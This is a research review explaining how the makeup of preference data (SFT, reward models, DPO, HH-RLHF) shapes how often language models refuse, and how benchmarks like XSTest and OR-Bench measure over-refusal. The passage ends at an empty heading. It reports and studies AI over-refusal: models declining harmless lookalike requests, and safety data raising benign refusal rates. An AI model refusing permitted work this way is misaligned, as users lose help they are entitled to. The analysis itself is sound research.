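# How the Composition of Preference Data Shapes Refusal and Caution in Language Models

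## How preference data teach a model when to refuse

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. After this stage, it will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Later training turns it into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some. The data for this training includes prompts with a response worth imitating, as well as *preference pairs*, which are prompts with two responses that a person or another model has labelled "chosen" (better) and "rejected" (worse). The content and proportions of these examples affect how often the finished model refuses and which requests it refuses.

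Harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Most developers would want a model to refuse a user who asks how to kill a person, but a user who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a computer program. The Python question is a *lookalike prompt*, a harmless request that shares words or form with harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a small test suite, from contrasts like this one.

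A model can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called *over-refusal*. Either error is easy to avoid if the other does not matter. Refusing every request avoids the first, though Röttger and colleagues remark that a model that does this is useless, and answering every request avoids the second.

Researchers need to measure both the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses (its benign refusal rate) and the share of harmful prompts that it refuses (its harmful-prompt refusal rate). Together, the two rates are the model's *operating point*. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports both rates for models tested on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused 8.3% of the harmless prompts and 69.9% of the harmful ones, ALLaM-7B refused 19.4% and 86.2%, and Fanar-1-9B refused 28.8% and 74.7%. ALLaM is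 better than Fanar on both counts. Neither ALLaM nor Qwen is better than the other on both, so the choice between them depends on which error is worse for whoever deploys the model. Likewise, a change to the training data can improve the operating point outright or reduce one error while increasing the other, and a fall in refusals alone does not show which happened.

The refusal rate on harmful prompts also does not directly measure how often a model gives harmful help, because a response can fail to refuse without being harmful. In a hand-annotated sample, Zbib and colleagues found 44 responses to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful or enabling, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused or irrelevant replies, and safe redirections.

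### From imitation to comparison

The usual sequence begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer supplies one response to each prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. If a harmful prompt is paired with a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that prompt and others that resemble it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) shows this spill-over in two mid-sized open models. After training on harmful prompts paired with refusals, the models resisted more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless lookalikes rose above 20%. The paper's explanation is that each training step on one prompt also shifts the output on prompts that the model represents in a similar way, which often include lookalikes.

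SFT can counter this with harmless prompts and helpful answers, but unlike a preference pair, it cannot mark a response as wrong. Two invented pairs, one for each of the requests above, show how a refusal can be either the preferred or the rejected response.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person and get away with it? | "I can't help with that. If you might hurt someone, please call an emergency line." | A list of methods |
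| How do I kill a Python process? | "Find its process number, then pass that number to the `kill` command." | "I can't help with killing." |

Developers use such pairs in two main ways. The older way is to train a *reward model*, which gives a response a numerical score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a dataset of $N$ preference pairs it is

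$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(s(x_i,c_i)-s(x_i,r_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $c_i$ its chosen response and $r_i$ its rejected one. The sum runs over all pairs, and $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the two responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the sum. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the pair adds 2.13.

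The loss for a preference pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a pair shows whether a refusal was preferred to a particular alternative, not whether the refusal is good in itself. Across many pairs, though, a reward model can learn shortcuts. If refusals win nearly every comparison in which they appear, the model can lower its loss by giving refusal phrases a high score on any prompt.

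The developer then has the language model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its result depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request about an email. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored a refusal above an informative answer, apparently treating the request as a breach of privacy, while one trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the answer higher.

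The newer way, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the reinforcement learning problem ties each response's reward to its probability under the language model, and that this relation can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. The result is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat{s}(x_i,c_i)-\hat{s}(x_i,r_i)\big), \qquad \hat{s}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

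Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, $p_0$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Together they define an implied score, $\hat{s}$, which replaces the reward model's score. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the rejected response has the higher implied score.

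### The features of a data mix

The two losses apply the same formula to every pair, regardless of its subject, so what the model learns about refusal depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Researchers vary this mix in several ways.

One is the share of safety prompts, which are prompts included to train or test caution. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, lists the sources of 200,000 prompts for one DPO stage. Three safety datasets supply 11,881 of them, or 5.9%. This share doesn't show how many refusals the training favoured. For each prompt, the chosen response came from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, so a safety pair might hold two refusals, two answers or one of each.

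The share of pairs in which a refusal is chosen is a separate feature from the share in which a refusal is rejected. Zbib and colleagues built two preference sets that differ in the share of rejected refusals. Both contain 10,000 harmful prompts, where a refusal is preferred to a harmful response, and 10,000 harmless prompts. In the first set, each harmless prompt has two helpful answers. In the second, each has a helpful answer that is preferred to a refusal. Refusals are chosen in 50% of the pairs in both sets, but only the second set contains direct evidence that refusing can be wrong.

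Harmless prompts also differ in how close they are to requests a model should refuse. A question about pasta is far from any such request, so a preference pair built on it presumably teaches the model little about where refusal should stop. *Borderline prompts* are closer. Some are lookalikes, which are harmless when read carefully, and others are requests on which reasonable people disagree, such as a question about picking locks from someone who gives no reason for asking.

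The wording and source of refusals can also affect how often a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement that the model will not help from the rationale, which explains why the request is a problem, and traces false refusals largely to the stock statement. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small Chinese and English model, reports that human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate when used as the chosen responses in DPO, while refusals generated by the model itself did not. It suggests this was because the human text was improbable under the SFT model, so training had to force the model towards it. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

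Finally, labels can conflict. One annotator may want the model to refuse the lock-picking question while another wants a straight answer, or a developer may merge two datasets that followed different rules. This produces *conflicting pairs*, preference pairs on the same or similar prompts where one label favours refusal and another favours an answer.

"The share of refusals" can mean several things. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 600 concern harmful prompts and 400 concern harmless lookalikes. On the harmful prompts, a refusal beats an answer in 450 pairs and another refusal in 150. On the lookalikes, an answer beats a refusal in 300 pairs and another answer in 100. The remaining 9,000 pairs contain no refusals.

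| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety prompts among all prompts | 10% |
| Pairs with a refusal as the chosen response | 6% |
| Pairs in which a refusal beats an answer | 4.5% |
| Pairs with a refusal as the rejected response | 4.5% |
| Pairs in which an answer beats a refusal | 3% |
| Safety pairs with a refusal as the chosen response | 60% |

A developer could double the first figure by adding either harmful prompts or lookalikes, but the two changes would probably push the benign refusal rate in opposite directions.

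Refusals also appear in datasets where nobody deliberately added them. *CompOrca* (2026) labels each of the 4.23 million examples in OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and responses, according to whether the response does what the prompt asks. All five labelling passes classified the same 1.28% of examples, about 54,000, as not doing so. Some of these have nothing to do with safety (for example, the passage did not contain the answer or the question made no sense). Still, a researcher who adds a known number of refusals to such a collection is adding to refusals that are already there.

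### The HH-RLHF dataset

Many experiments on refusal use HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The "helpful" part comes from conversations in which paid workers sought assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. The "harmless" part comes from conversations in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the less harmful one becomes the preferred response for training. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 monthly downloads of HH-RLHF as of October 2026, and at least 501 public reward models trained on it.

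Because the data are divided into helpfulness and harmlessness parts, researchers can change the proportions in an experiment by sampling more from one part. The chosen response in the harmlessness part is whichever of the two the worker found less harmful, so it may be a refusal, an evasive reply or a slightly milder version of the same bad answer. The balance also depends on which rounds of collection researchers include. In the first round, Bai and colleagues gathered 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Two later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, which lowers the harmlessness share of the total to about 27%.

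### Why results from SFT may not carry over to preference pairs

Much of the controlled evidence on how data composition affects refusal comes from supervised fine-tuning, and only part of it comes from preference pairs. There are good reasons not to assume that results from one hold for the other.

SFT raises the probability of the response it trains on. DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of two responses, which can happen even as both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable. They then used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe prompts, and the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of such prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the training prompts, both responses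 were refusals. When the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are that similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one, and the lost probability can go to answers that comply. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the fall. Counting the chosen refusals in the data would not have predicted it.

Preference training can also undo some of what a model learned in SFT, even when the preference data contain nothing aimed at safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports this effect in models that had learned to refuse in SFT and then went through DPO on Chatbot Arena data, in which ordinary users compare the responses of two chatbots. Across three sets of harmful prompts, refusals fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points in one version of the model and 6.8 points in a version that had been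 trained on safety-related text late in its initial training.

In other cases the second stage reduces excess refusals caused by the first. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after SFT lowered the benign refusal rate to 11%, close to that of the base model, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. However, the writing got worse, and raters judged 94–95% of the refusals after DPO to be of low quality. This is consistent with DPO's loss, which compares two responses and does not directly reward fluency.

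The same kind of preference data can make one model less cautious and another more cautious. Zbib and colleagues applied DPO after SFT to several models, using the set in which helpful answers are preferred to refusals on harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on benign prompts and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. Llama-3-8B's rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on benign prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones, even though half of its training pairs had a refusal as the rejected response.

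## How over-refusal is measured and what the scores can show

A refusal rate depends on which prompts researchers test and how they decide whether a response is a refusal. Many studies take their harmless prompts from XSTest or OR-Bench, two benchmarks that differ in both respects.

### The construction of XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, starting with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some types rely on double meanings or figures of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?"). Others place a violent act in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or request private details about a fictional character. The researchers then edited the safe prompts as lightly as they could to produce 200 unsafe ones. They decided which prompts were safe without using outside annotators.

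They also labelled the responses by hand. A direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance even if the answer is wrong. A response that only suggests an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as a full refusal. A response that refuses but also answers counts as a partial refusal. Two annotators labelled each response, and they agreed on 94–98% of responses, depending on the model.

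*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models for almost every step of building its benchmark. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one five ways to sound harmful but be safe to answer. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. When they flagged a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the three judged that answer safe. About 80,000 prompts passed, and 600 of those that failed make up OR-Bench-Toxic.

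OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a random sample of 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large models refused. GPT-4 labels the responses to the Hard-1K and Toxic sets, and both direct and indirect refusals count.

This selection makes Hard-1K scores high by design. Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of the full set but 91.0% of Hard-1K, and Llama 3 70B refused 2.2% and 37.7%. Both were among the models whose refusals were used to select the hard prompts, which puts them at a disadvantage against other models. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump after selecting harmless prompts that models represent internally much like prompts they tend to refuse. Llama-2-7B refused 6% of an OR-Bench-style pool and 61% of the selected prompts. Refusal rates on harmless prompts are therefore not comparable across test sets.

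### Older and newer scores

The best-known XSTest scores are out of date. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, which leaves little room to distinguish leading models.

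More specialised prompts still produce large differences between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design questions. The questions come in sets of three that share a task and differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models, but those that refused more often were not always more accurate. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best by Youden's J, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of false alarms, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

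A model that rarely over-refuses can also be worse at handling harmful requests. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Some refusals by deployed models come from restrictions the provider applies around the model. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models. The stated reason for 99.4% of them was a restriction on cyber content. Weidener and colleagues found a single policy code on 99.8% of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models, and they attribute the high refusal rate more to how the models were accessed than to the trained models themselves. The user is refused in either case, but a provider's block is poor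 evidence about preference data. Jordan logged such blocks separately.

### Recognising a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared both this method and GPT-4's judgments against their own hand labels. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for full refusals and the second for partial refusals.

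| Model and prompts | Hand labels | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt, safe | 38% + 21.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% + 5.6% |
| GPT-4, safe | 6.4% + 2% | 13.2% | 6.4% + 0% |
| Mistral 7B, unsafe | 23.5% + 12.5% | 7.5% | 26.5% + 1% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt, unsafe | 87.5% + 9% | 67% | 67.5% + 1% |

Phrase matching overcounted GPT-4's refusals of safe prompts. For a question about a dead hamster, it counted a helpful reply that began with condolences as a refusal. On unsafe prompts, it found only a fifth of the refusals that annotators saw in Mistral 7B's responses. Phrase matching and the other automatic method still ranked the models on safe prompts in the same order as the annotators did.

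Changing the training data may shift a model's refusal rate by only a few percentage points, so a measure used in such an experiment must do more than rank very different models correctly. Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching and GPT-4 gave refusal rates that differed by 0.2 points for Claude 3 Opus but by 5.5 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training data can also change how a model words its refusals. If a model trained on a new data mix explains the problem instead of saying "I cannot", a phrase matcher will count fewer refusals even if the model declines just as often.

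*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful text would miss over-refusal, because it would correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as safe content. The paper also notes that phrase matching is less reliable for base models, which have not yet learned standard refusal wording.

Partial refusals are the hardest to classify. GPT-4 labelled 5.6% of Llama 2's responses to safe prompts as partial refusals, while human annotators labelled 21.6% that way. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, nine of 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped on the riskiest prompts, and a yes-or-no label cannot record both. Llama 2 sometimes objected to a request about killing time at an airport and then gave useful suggestions, so a researcher who cut the response after its first sentence would count a full refusal. Providers can also interrupt a response, and 24 of the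 refusals in *GlobeBench* came with partial text.

Models used as judges have their own restrictions, which can prevent them from labelling some responses. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of Mistral 7B's most harmful responses, and Röttger and colleagues counted these as full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and the provider's service returned no usable label for 5 of 100 items. Human annotators had labelled four of those five as non-compliance. Dropping such items makes the remaining sample unrepresentative.

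### Disputed labels

A benign refusal rate measures errors only if the prompts are harmless. Cui and colleagues tested the three-model vote they used to screen out harmful prompts on 100 prompts and found it 93% accurate, though it passed 16% of the harmful ones. The reference labels were set by a majority of five votes, one of which was the three-model panel's, so the measured accuracy is probably slightly too high. They calculate that if 10% of the candidate prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful.

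The share of harmful prompts could be much higher in Hard-1K, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that is harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that at least three models refuse 90% of the mislabelled harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Selecting the prompts refused by at least three models would then raise the harmful share from 1.8% to about 25%. Cui and colleagues warn that the dataset may contain toxic or debatable prompts.

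Some disagreement over which prompts to refuse comes from different standards. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts. For example, Claude 3 Opus flagged a request for money-making strategies that are morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal. Its 91.0% refusal rate on Hard-1K partly reflects this stricter standard, not only a failure to understand the prompts.

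People also disagree about what is harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreements to mistakes, unclear instructions and differences in values. One mistake is to mark a safe response as unsafe because the prompt was unsafe. Better instructions might prevent that, but they will not settle a dispute over values, such as how much sexual information a model should give.

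### When a non-refusal is not harmful help

Labels on harmful prompts cause the opposite problem. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found only 1,535 harmful responses (3.7%) in 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses. Two annotators judged a sample of 1,050 pairs. The prompt's label matched one annotator's judgement of the exchange only 61% of the time, and most mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the pairs, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

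A response may also be harmless only because it is incoherent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, found that "ambiguous" safety labels cluster on poor or hard-to-interpret responses, so these labels partly measure the model's ability. The hand-annotated Arabic sample in the previous section also contained confused replies and safe redirections. In an experiment on preference data, the refusal rate on harmful prompts could therefore fall because the model gives harmful help more often, redirects tactfully more often, or writes worse in general. Researchers have to label harmful content separately to tell these apart.

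### The audit of 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on four benchmarks. They used language models to classify each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They compared the share of benign prompts that each model refused with the share of toxic prompts on which it produced unsafe content.

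The two were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Three models show the spread on OR-Bench:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts with unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that a high refusal rate does not make a model safe and that a low one does not make it dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the two rates are unrelated. Airavata, which refuses nearly four times as many benign prompts as any other model in the audit, has a large effect on the correlation. Without it, r for the paper's OR-Bench figures changes to about −0.40, in the direction of a trade-off, although with 20 models that could still be chance (p is about 0.08). With all 21 models, a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.31.

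Harmful compliance rates also depend on which judge scores the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose over-refusal rates agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.990) but whose harmful compliance rates agreed poorly (r = 0.356). On one benchmark, the unsafe compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. They also had a human check 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and report that the human agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. Those counts total 88, which is impossible if all three chose among the same labels, so the check does not show which judge is better. Random error of this kind in harmful compliance rates usually pulls their correlation with other measures towards zero.

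Cui and colleagues had found a strong rank correlation, 0.89 across 32 models, between refusing Hard-1K prompts and refusing toxic prompts. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures. Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a toxic prompt as acceptance, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe content. A model that answers harmful requests with safe advice therefore looks permissive by the first measure and safe by the second.

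### Comparing models and changing one model's data

Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer changes one model's data. The table shows four invented models before and after each receives the same extra safety data. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless prompts refused, and the second is the share of harmful prompts that get harmful help.

| Model | Before | After |
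|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 5% | 6%, 2% |
| B | 2%, 15% | 6%, 12% |
| C | 10%, 5% | 14%, 2% |
| D | 10%, 15% | 14%, 12% |

Across the four models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful help is exactly zero in both the before and after measurements. Yet in every model, over-refusal rose by 4 points and harmful help fell by 3. Testing each model only once would not reveal this tradeoff.

This is because a model's rates of answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones depend both on how well it can tell the two apart and on how cautious it is when unsure. Models differ in how well they make this distinction, so some, like Qwen-2.5-7B, can make few errors of either kind and others, like Airavata, can make many of both. Differences in this skill push the correlation between the two error rates up and differences in caution push it down, so the effects can cancel across a varied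 group of models. Adding refusals to a single model's training data may mainly change its caution, in which case reducing one kind of error will increase the other.

Tests within one model often show that refusals of safe and unsafe prompts rise together. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety-focused system prompt to Mistral 7B, full and partial refusals combined rose from 36% to 96.5% on unsafe prompts and from 1.6% to 18.8% on safe ones. Cui and colleagues tried a similar instruction on four models, and both rates rose in each, though not equally. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10.

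Training experiments address the question more directly than system prompts, which leave the trained model unchanged. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on a small safety dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, rose from 40.4 to 62.0, while its XSTest score, where higher means less over-refusal, fell from 96.4 to 80.0. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose from 65.2 to 77.6, and its XSTest score fell only from 93.6 to 90.8. A training method that added specialised safety components to Llama raised its safety score to 90.8 and its XSTest score to 94.0, both higher than the original model's. A trade-off within one model is therefore common but not inevitable, and its size depends on the model and the method.

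### From benchmark scores to claims about data

A benchmark score alone gives very little information about a model's training data. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because the data were not public. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models of the same family behave alike across generations, and took this as a sign that later training matters more than architecture. Their interpretation is plausible, but models in a family also share developers, earlier training data and much of their design, which could also explain the similarity. The differences between families were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

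To link a refusal score to the preference data, researchers need to train the same starting model on mixes that differ in one known respect and test every version in the same way. They should report refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts for the starting model and each version, and count partial refusals and harmful content separately. People should also check a sample of the automatic labels for each version's responses, since a detector may be more accurate on one version's wording than another's.

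Test conditions can produce differences as large as the effects under study. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, the refusal rates of three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points across four alternative system prompts. Refusals also vary by chance. When Jordan sent refused prompts to the same model four more times, every model refused some of them only part of the time, with between 9 and 144 such prompts per model.

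Small test sets add uncertainty. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the difference between refusing 4% and 8% is ten prompts. If a model refuses 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, not including the variation between training runs. Researchers can estimate that variation by repeating the training with different random seeds.

Researchers also have to specify how the data differs between the models they compare. Adding 1,000 refusals to a dataset raises both the share of refusals and the amount of training. Replacing 1,000 other examples with refusals keeps the dataset the same size but removes the effect those examples had on the model, so the result depends on whether they were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones or ordinary questions about cooking.

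## What the training objective predicts about refusal shares and conflicting pairs

In a simplified case, the reward-model and DPO losses predict exactly how refusals in the data affect a model. Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses to one prompt, a refusal $R$ and an answer $A$, and that a fraction $q$ of them prefer the refusal. Suppose also that the model can represent any outcome, that it only gives one of these two responses, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training meets none of these conditions, but the result shows which features of the data should matter and gives a baseline for judging experiments.

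### One prompt and divided annotators

Let $\Delta$ be the refusal's score minus the answer's. Each comparison that favours the refusal adds $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ to the loss and each one that favours the answer adds $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the average loss is

$$L(\Delta)=-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(\Delta)-q$. The loss is therefore lowest where the predicted probability of preferring the refusal, $\sigma(\Delta)$, equals the share of annotators who preferred it:

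$$\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The ideal gap is about 0.85 if 70% of annotators prefer the refusal, and zero if they split evenly. If they all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is ideal. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*.

In DPO, the gap between the implied scores is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the change in the odds of refusing, meaning the probability of $R$ divided by the probability of $A$. Setting that gap equal to the ideal one gives

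$$\frac{p(R\mid x)}{p(A\mid x)}=\frac{p_0(R\mid x)}{p_0(A\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and shows that it also holds for RLHF. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a 70% majority multiplies the odds of refusing by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. The table applies the formula to a reference model that refuses the prompt 10% of the time.

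| Annotators who prefer the refusal | Score gap | Odds multiplied by ($\beta=0.1$) | Refusal rate after training ($\beta=0.1$) | Refusal rate after training ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.0002 | 0.002% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 45% | 12% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% | 50% |

A modest majority can thus make a model refuse almost every time. A single label also matters a great deal when the vote is close. If ten annotators split five to five, the odds of refusal don't change, but if one of them switches to the refusal, making it six to four, the odds rise by a factor of 58.

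Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, based on work from 2022 to 2024. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty for leaving the reference model, the trained model would always give the response the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 51%. They call this extreme case preference collapse. They also show that the reference model's biases persist through training. In the last column of the table, 70% of annotators prefer the refusal, but the model refuses only 21% of the time because it refused 10% of the time before training.

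This amplification can be useful. Rafailov and colleagues argue that if half of people hold a misconception, a model should know about it but not repeat it half the time. A developer with a settled refusal policy presumably wants the same consistency. If the minority labels are mistakes, amplification works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, and much of it is thought to be noise. But if 30% of annotators favor answering the lock-picking question for well-considered reasons, the ideal DPO model with $\beta=0.1$ will still almost never answer it.

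### Why trained models usually stop short

Conflicting labels partly cancel, which slows training. At the start, $\Delta$ is zero and the slope of the loss is $0.5-q$, so a 70% majority gives a net push of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for unanimous labels. The push weakens as the gap approaches its ideal size. For $\Delta$ to reach 0.85 with $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of refusing must rise by about 8.5, and a short training run at a low learning rate may end well before that. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early does not remove the bias, because the objective still has the same target.

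Most prompts in a real dataset also appear in only one pair, so their $q$ is 0 or 1 and the ideal gap is infinite. An intermediate $q$ arises mainly when the model treats different prompts alike, which depends on how it generalises. The effect of the labels also depends on the objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses IPO, an alternative designed to reduce overfitting that uses preference probabilities directly instead of their log-odds. In the two-response case, IPO's objective multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{(q-0.5)/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 7.4 when 70% of labels favour refusal and 148 when all of them do, so the same labels would have a much smaller effect than under DPO.

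A model also cannot set its behaviour on each prompt independently, because the same parameters produce all its responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then reaches a compromise in which each comparison counts in proportion to how often it appears. Duplicating all the pairs on one prompt leaves $q$ unchanged and would not affect an ideal model, but it gives that prompt more weight in the compromise.

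In the smallest example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that raises the first response's probability as it lowers the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training raises the first response's probability and so makes the second, which is the best response, less likely than before. This happens even with unlimited data whose labels follow the true rewards.

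Giving each response a single score can also fail to fit the data when there are more than two kinds of response. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a refusal to a full answer, and 60% prefer the full answer to a cautious one. Under single scores, these figures imply that 78% should prefer the refusal to the cautious answer. But annotators might well prefer the cautious answer, and then no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove this error. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), training instead finds the closest fit that scores allow.

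That fit depends on which responses the developer included. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with annotators of different types in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two other responses, even with unlimited data. The share of cautious answers in a dataset could therefore affect whether the model prefers a refusal to a full answer.

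### Prompts the model cannot tell apart

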